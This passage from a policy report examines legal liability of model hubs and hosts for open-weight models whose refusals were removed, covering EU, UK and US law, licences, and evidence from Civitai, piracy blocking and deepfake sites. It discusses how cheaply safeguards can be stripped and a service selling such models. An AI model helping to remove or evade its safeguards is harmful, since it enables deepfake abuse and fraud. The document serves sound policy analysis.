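Running the model could weaken the hub's protection in Europe too, because Article 6 covers the storage of information that a user provides. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a host can lose the exemption by taking an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. Those cases concerned marketplaces and video sites, and it is unsettled how they apply to a hub that runs a customer's model or a service that trains one.

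Section 512 would not help a worried member of the public, who owns no copyright in the model. Writers or photographers could claim that the weights contain copies of their work, and European courts have disagreed about this. In November 2025 England's High Court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics they had memorised. Such a claim would apply equally to the original model with its refusals in place.

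### Intimate images and child abuse

The Take It Down Act sets a firmer deadline for a narrower kind of material. Once the person shown in a non-consensual intimate image sends a valid request, a covered platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule applies to realistic AI-made images as well as photographs. A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

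The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this part of the law on May 19, 2026. The week before, it had sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (FTC, 2026). Hugging Face was not one of them, but the law may still apply to it. The law covers public services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. Its examples of such content include images, games and audio files but not models, though the list is not exhaustive.

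Even if a hub is a covered platform, the 48-hour rule wouldn't apply to a language model, because a language model is not an "intimate visual depiction". The rule probably wouldn't apply to an image model trained to depict a real woman naked either. The hub would have to remove a sample picture from the model's page but could keep hosting the weights that produced it.

The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The letters said the companies appeared to lack a way for victims to request removal of images on their platforms, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. In its template for the letters, the FTC notes that staff had not formally determined that anyone broke the law. The letters concern missing removal procedures, so they don't establish that offering the tool is itself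 a violation.

Minnesota went further and passed a law against the tools themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law was due to take effect on August 1, 2026, and asked the court to block it temporarily. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. Frank's order did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Masnick considers the law badly drafted because it isn't limited to images made without consent.

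Britain has an offence that explicitly addresses hosts' position. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Directors can also be guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

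An internet service that stores such a generator for a user does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This exemption covers storage and transmission. A company that runs the generator for its users also supplies a service, so it would probably need another defence, such as having had no reason to suspect what the file was.

An ordinary language model without refusals would probably not qualify as a generator, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. A prosecutor might argue that a model that writes instructions for an image generator "facilitates" the images, but would still have to show that the model was "made or adapted for" that purpose. An image model trained on abuse material is a much clearer case. A notice to the host would therefore need to cite how someone trained or marketed the model.

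The offence did not take effect when the Act received Royal Assent on April 29, and in July the official text still marked it as not yet in force. The Act also contains a separate offence aimed at nudification tools, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. It includes a duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

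Criminal bans on possessing models that generate child sexual abuse material create a problem for anyone who wants to test models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. Without permission, a hub that runs models to find such generators could itself risk prosecution.

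### The EU ban on AI that makes intimate images

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, bans companies from placing on the market or putting into service AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

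A provider breaks the ban in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the material. The second is when the system's design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct reported misuse. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if its purpose in using the system is to make the material.

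An explanatory paragraph in the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, data cleaning, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection and a way for people to report problems. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If people get around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, so an open-source developer who cannot recall downloaded copies presumably has to do less than a company running a website.

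It is unclear whether removing a model's refusals counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the original developer is not responsible for what altered copies do. But if free software can remove refusals in minutes, a regulator might decide that the change isn't significant and that the developer should have foreseen it. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before lawmakers agreed the final text, argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this position, but leaves regulators to decide which precautions are enough.

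The person who removes the safeguards and publishes the result is more exposed to the ban, since the new version lacks those safeguards. But under the AI Act, placing on the market covers only products supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if they are free, so a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may fall outside this part of the ban. The Act also distinguishes a system, such as an app with a user interface, from the model inside it, so it is less certain that the ban covers a file of weights alone.

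The ban gives complainants a law to cite, though it does not remove a host's protection under the DSA. A notice about a hosted image app could state that the app undresses identifiable people, that anyone can reproduce the result with a simple request, and that the app has no filter. Bouchaud and Semenzin gathered much of this evidence in their audit of Hugging Face, although they tested the models on an AI-generated person, who is not identifiable. The app's developer would normally be the provider, but a hub that kept running the app after a well-supported notice would risk losing its own protection.

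None of this applies to a model that produces only text. The ban covers realistic images, video, audio and "similar material", so a language model with its refusals removed can describe a named woman in sexual detail without falling under it.

### Who counts as the provider of an altered model

The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider, but their duties cover only the modification.

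Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how the Commission will apply the law.

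Removing safeguards takes far less compute than these thresholds. If a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 1 million tokens uses about one five-millionth of the threshold. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 used about a thousandth of the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models and a tenth of the threshold for ordinary models.

The Commission treats the amount of computing used in a modification as a sign of whether it has substantially changed what a model can do. This works reasonably well for companies that add new abilities, but removing safeguards mostly exposes abilities the model already has. Someone could cut a model's refusal rate from over 90 percent to under 10 percent without having to give the Commission any documentation. A hub that only stores other people's models isn't their provider, because the guidelines assign that role to the developer who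 uploads the model.

### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

A developer can restrict by contract what the law allows. Thinking Machines Lab's terms for its Inkling models forbid people to remove the safeguards for prohibited purposes or to "assist, permit, or enable" others to break the rules. The terms also make anyone who offers the model through a product or service responsible for the people who use it.

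Under that last term, a company that runs Inkling for its customers may be responsible to Thinking Machines for what those customers do. It is less clear that a hub accepts the policy by storing a copy that somebody else uploaded.

Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models goes further and prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures for any purpose. Many other open-weight models come with standard open-source licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow modification and have no terms about refusals, so people who alter those models don't break the licence.

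Normally, only the developer can enforce these terms. A fraud victim can't sue an uploader for breaking a contract with Meta, and neither can a hub, although a hub can make compliance with licences a condition of using its service. The developer could sue the uploader, if it can identify them, or send the hub a notice under Section 512 claiming that the altered copy infringes its copyright.

The copyright claim could fail at two points. A model's weights may not be protected, because US copyright law covers only works with a human author and an automatic process calculates the weights. If they are protected, the developer must show that the broken licence term is a condition of the permission to copy or modify the model. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that breaking such a condition in an open-source licence can be infringement, but other licence terms are only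 promises, which the developer must enforce as a contract. As of 2025, no US court was known to have decided whether copyright protects weights or whether a ban on removing safeguards is such a condition.

With Inkling, the hub would also have to know that the uploader removed the safeguards for a prohibited purpose, which it cannot tell from the weights. Meta's flat ban would be easier to apply, but altered Llama models have been easy to find on Hugging Face for years. A developer earns little by acting against them and may annoy the researchers and hobbyists who make its models popular.

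### Bills before Congress

Among federal proposals, the bills on identity checks for cloud customers most clearly apply to hosts. Others focus on AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Neither draft had become law by early December.

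Such a law might cover intermediaries, depending on its definitions. "Developer" could include a person who fine-tunes a model, and perhaps a service that does the training for them, but it would be hard to read the term as including a hub that stores the file. But if the government blocked a model whose weights were already public, an order against the developer would achieve little unless hubs also took down their copies.

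### Should hosts be liable?

The argument for liability is strongest where the host earns money from the harmful activity and could cheaply reduce it. Victims often cannot identify an anonymous uploader, while the hub is a known company that can pay damages and delete the file. Under Section 230, an American hub faces almost no legal risk if it ignores a detailed warning about a file it stores. If a small group of uploaders accounts for most downloads, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found, the hub could reduce access considerably without reviewing millions of models.

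The main objection is that a host facing liability will remove too much. At the rates used earlier for human review, spending 24 minutes on a complaint costs $40. Deleting the model costs nothing, and a free upload brings the hub little income. A host that weighs only its own costs will therefore delete the model in most doubtful cases.

Experience with notice and takedown supports this concern. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample from more than 108 million copyright requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30 percent raised some question about their validity. Many of that 30 percent may have been justified, so the figure is not an error rate. Around 70 percent showed no obvious problem, so the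 system also dealt with a great deal of real infringement.

In two experiments, most hosts that received flawed complaints removed more than they had to. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it from a free email account. Seven took it down. In a 2011 study for the Centre for Internet and Society in India, Rishabh Dara sent flawed notices to seven online services, and six removed more than the law required. Both studies are old and their samples are tiny.

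Complaints about altered models would be harder to judge. A provider could have recognised the Dutch text as old by reading it, but a hub has to run a model to find out whether it refuses. If it doesn't, the cause might be harmless fine-tuning, or the model might be a base model that was never trained to refuse. A competitor or an angry user could exploit that uncertainty. Researchers who share abliterated models to study how refusals work would be among the most likely to have their models removed.

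Critics of recent changes in US law make a similar argument about speech. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The digital rights group EFF expects the Ninth Circuit's ruling to encourage services to delete lawful posts after baseless legal threats, or to stop hosting speech altogether. These are predictions, but the Take It Down Act has no counter-notice procedure and no penalty for false notices, which is a good reason to expect more mistakes than under Section 512.

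Small hosts would struggle most. NVIDIA can hire lawyers for Hugging Face, but a university or a volunteer-run site might stop accepting models after one threatening letter. The DSA partly allows for this by exempting small companies from some duties, such as running an internal complaint system, but they must still accept notices.

Lawmakers could limit over-removal by attaching stricter duties to running a model than to storing it. A company that runs an app can add a filter instead of deleting the app. It also earns or spends money on each use, and can see which apps are popular. For stored weights, the law could require hosts to act on specific evidence of an unlawful purpose and give the uploader a chance to reply. This would put lawful research at less risk than requiring hosts to remove every model that has stopped refusing. It would also leave most abliterated models online.

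## Where the activity goes when an intermediary refuses

A hub that takes down a model removes only its own copy. People who want the model may give up or find it elsewhere. The best-documented example is Civitai's ban on image models of real people.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

By late 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Most of the models on the site were adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters in January 2025, about 15 percent of which imitated a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the study behind the Oxford Internet Institute's figure of 35,000 deepfake models, reports that those models were downloaded almost 15 million times. Users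 uploaded almost 2,400 more deepfake models in December 2024.

Civitai's rules already prohibited explicit deepfakes, but users kept asking for them. Under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, Civitai stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It then lost its card processor anyway, and from May 23, 2025, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

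The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even harmless ones. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the removal that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe as a reason.

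Uploaders could still access their models for a short time before Civitai deleted them. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the first policy changes made a ban look likely. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, under names that did not reveal what they were.

Wagner and Cetinic's list of the deleted models included an exact hash for each file, and 404 Media used their data to find the copies. Hugging Face could have used the same list to block identical files without examining each one. It did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the copies.

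In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face links to some of the models, and the company removed some but not all of them. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face did not ban them at the time. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that some or all of those accounts' content was gone, though most of the accounts remained. Hugging Face still hosted many similar tools, including more than a dozen from one user for making fake nudes of people in and around politics.

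Other Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. That July, it also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art described the restriction as temporary.

The ban clearly made the models harder to find, but no published figure shows whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result or only got the models elsewhere. The 15 million downloads came before the ban, and there is no comparable count for the copies. Adapters that people had already downloaded kept working. The 2026 audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin found that demand remained but had no earlier measurement to compare it with.

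### What people can run at home

Someone who already has an altered model and a computer that can run it no longer needs an intermediary. The main limit is memory. A model's weights take up roughly

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

bytes. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, and hobbyists often compress them to about 4 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 70 × 10^9 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 35 gigabytes (GB), plus some working space. The table applies this to several sizes.

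| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What can run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | One high-end consumer graphics card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a desktop with unusually large memory |
| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 350 GB | A data-centre server |

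The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 GB of memory, so the largest models most enthusiasts can run in 2026 have roughly 30 to 70 billion parameters. The $400 laptop that an AI security executive mentioned to NPR could run only the smallest models in the table. A few people own workstations that can hold much larger models, but these machines cost thousands of dollars.

Intermediaries have more influence over the most capable open-weight models, because nearly everyone who uses an altered copy of a model the size of GLM-5.3 has to keep renting a machine or paying a company to run it. Publishing the altered weights therefore doesn't let everyone use the model. But GPU hosts normally can't tell what a customer's model is answering, so much of this influence depends on companies that run the models themselves and can choose which ones to offer.

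### Other hosts, file sharing and paid access

People can also look for a host in another country, but foreign companies have rules and reputations too, so they may also refuse. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment campaigns. The American company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from cyberattacks in September 2022, and a Russian competitor that was still protecting it withdrew two days later. The forum eventually came back on servers run by a company its owner had founded, which shows that a group with enough determination and money can host itself.

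On file-sharing networks, users send pieces of a file directly to each other without a host, so no company can delete every copy. But a file remains available only while enough people keep sharing it, which is hard to sustain for a model of several hundred gigabytes. Small adapters are much easier to share. Downloaders also lose the malware scans that a hub provides.

The easiest alternative for someone with no equipment is to pay for access to an altered open-weight model. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a start-up that began selling such access in September 2026, with a version of GLM-5.3 among its models. Mills writes for a small news site and doesn't say how many customers the company has. The company offers audit logs and lets business customers add their own restrictions, so some of its customers may be security teams with a lawful purpose.

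At the $2 per GPU hour used earlier, a server with 16 GPUs would cost $32 an hour, which is more than the cheapest plan costs per month. A subscription therefore removes much of the obstacle posed by a large model's size. However, a company that sells access openly needs a payment processor, a host and a web address, and any of those suppliers can drop it. This makes the company easier to pressure than an anonymous person sharing a file, though Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing card payments.

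### Does making it harder help?

The main argument against policing by intermediaries is that one person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone. Suppose 100 people each try this with a new model, and intermediaries stop 95 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so an altered copy is almost certain to appear. To reduce the chance of a copy appearing to 1 percent, intermediaries would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts, far more than any of the checks on fine-tuning can.

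Intermediaries therefore can't realistically keep altered models from existing, but they may still affect how many people use them. This is why Alan Woodward's complaint to Stokel-Walker was about mass distribution.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, make the fullest case for this kind of friction. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards at one company are pointless once another has released a model without them. They point out that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers, and that a small obstacle may deter them. They cite piracy research in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They also argue that large companies' early decisions influence what users come to see as normal.

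The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2, but version 1 was still available, and people who wanted pornography kept using it. On Civitai, searches for three sexual terms returned more than 179,000 images made with version 1 and only 128 made with version 2. Kamachee and colleagues take this as proof that filtering works. Filtering did make version 2 less useful for pornography, but it had much less effect on pornography overall because users had an easy alternative.

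### What happened after comparable removals

Nobody has measured how the use of altered language models changes when a hub removes them. The closest evidence comes from studies of pirate websites, a harassment forum and deepfake sites.

The piracy studies are the best designed. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. They tracked individual users' browsing and compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the blocks worked, the frequent visitors should have changed their behaviour more.

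In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the most popular site. Its users moved to other pirate sites or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide where a user is connecting from, and did not use legal services more. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell, and affected users' visits to legal subscription sites rose by 7 to 12 percent. Danaher and colleagues found evidence that the effort of finding and learning to use another site explained the difference.

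The 2014 blocks cut visits to the blocked sites by 90 percent, but total piracy among affected users by only 22 percent, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020). Traffic to a blocked site is therefore a poor measure of a block's success. Heavier users were more likely to turn to VPNs. Researchers later found a similar pattern in India, where two waves of blocking increased visits to legal sites by 8.1 and 3.1 percent without significantly increasing visits to unblocked pirate sites (TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

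In *The benefits and costs of website-blocking legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) complain that European governments have paid little attention to website blocking's "apparently limited effectiveness", its risk of blocking lawful material and its cost to internet companies.

The comparison between piracy and altered models is imperfect in two ways. First, pirates can switch to Netflix, which offers much the same films. A security researcher who can't find an altered model might likewise accept a vetted version of a closed one, but a criminal has no lawful substitute. Second, the effect of a shutdown depends on how easily people can replace what it removes. Legal film sales rose after the authorities closed Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, whereas closing a German site that only listed links led to new sites with the same links. A model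 hub also stores the files, but someone can restore an altered model with one upload, which is much easier than replacing Megaupload's collection.

Casual users were more likely than core members to leave Kiwi Farms after Cloudflare dropped the forum on September 3, 2022. Vu and colleagues had a complete copy of the forum's public posts and compared activity before and after that date. Other companies also dropped the forum, and it twice went silent for about a week. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87 percent of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members.

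There was little sign that the missing users had gone elsewhere. Activity on the forum's Telegram channels rose sharply while it was offline but faded when it returned, and the main rival forum saw no significant increase. The publicity brought in newcomers, and worldwide searches for the forum briefly rose sevenfold. Vu and colleagues had no comparison group, and they can't rule out a later recovery because their data end in December 2022. Their findings may also not apply to models, since a forum depends on people gathering in one place and a model works just as well for one person alone.

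The evidence on deepfakes is closer to the Civitai case and much less hopeful. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed on May 5, 2025, after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. It estimates what would have happened in each deepfake section without the two events by combining data from other pornographic sections of the same site.

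Activity went up. One site averaged 737 more deepfake posts a week than the estimate, and 111 more new contributors. A second had 103 more posts a week in its AI-generated category, though two related categories showed no significant change. On the discussion site 4chan, a board for sexual requests had 3,294 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86 percent began with a request for a deepfake.

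The timing is less clear than these averages suggest. On the first site, the rise began in March, before either event, possibly because of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the House vote, and there were too few boards to compare it with for the result there to be strong by the usual statistical standard. Activity rose on all three sites, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure every place where it might have fallen.

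Still, people moving from MrDeepfakes are unlikely to account for the whole increase. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of around 134 a week, although it may have been busier towards the end. The increase on the first site alone was more than five times that average. Deepfakes were probably becoming more popular anyway. The study period also includes the four months after Civitai's ban, so any reduction in deepfake-making from the ban was too small to stop the growth on these sites.

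These results conflict less than they seem to. Blocking one site among many mostly moved its users elsewhere, while blocking dozens at once, or having one company after another refuse service, also made some people stop. When Civitai banned models of real people, users could still upload them to Hugging Face, which was free and well known. If Hugging Face had refused the same files from the start, the archive would have needed a less convenient host and might have reached fewer people.

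### Casual, motivated and skilled users

An intermediary is most likely to stop casual users, who may be curious or angry and download an altered model because they come across it in a list. Most of the casual members of Kiwi Farms left when the forum became unreliable, and people like them would probably lose interest in a model they could no longer find on a hub. But refusing to host a model stops them only if nothing equally easy is available. People can use nudify apps without knowing what a model hub is, and OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026.

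People with a strong motive but little skill will look harder, and they can pay or ask someone to help. Civitai let users offer a reward for a model or image they couldn't make themselves. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these offers, 84 percent of which had ended with a reward. At least 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, and a fairly small group of users accounted for most of those. Removing models from hubs would take up this group's time and money but wouldn't stop many of them while companies sell access for $20 a month. Those companies' payment processors and hosts could do more here than a hub can. Buyers also leave a payment record, unlike people who download a free model.

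Skilled users can alter a small model on their own computer, so a change in a hub's rules may not affect them. They still have to rent GPUs to alter the largest models, but Anthropic estimates that this would cost an experienced team $1,200, which is not much for a criminal group. An identity check on that rental is unlikely to stop the work. If one of these users publishes the result, hubs and sellers then decide how easily everyone else can get it.
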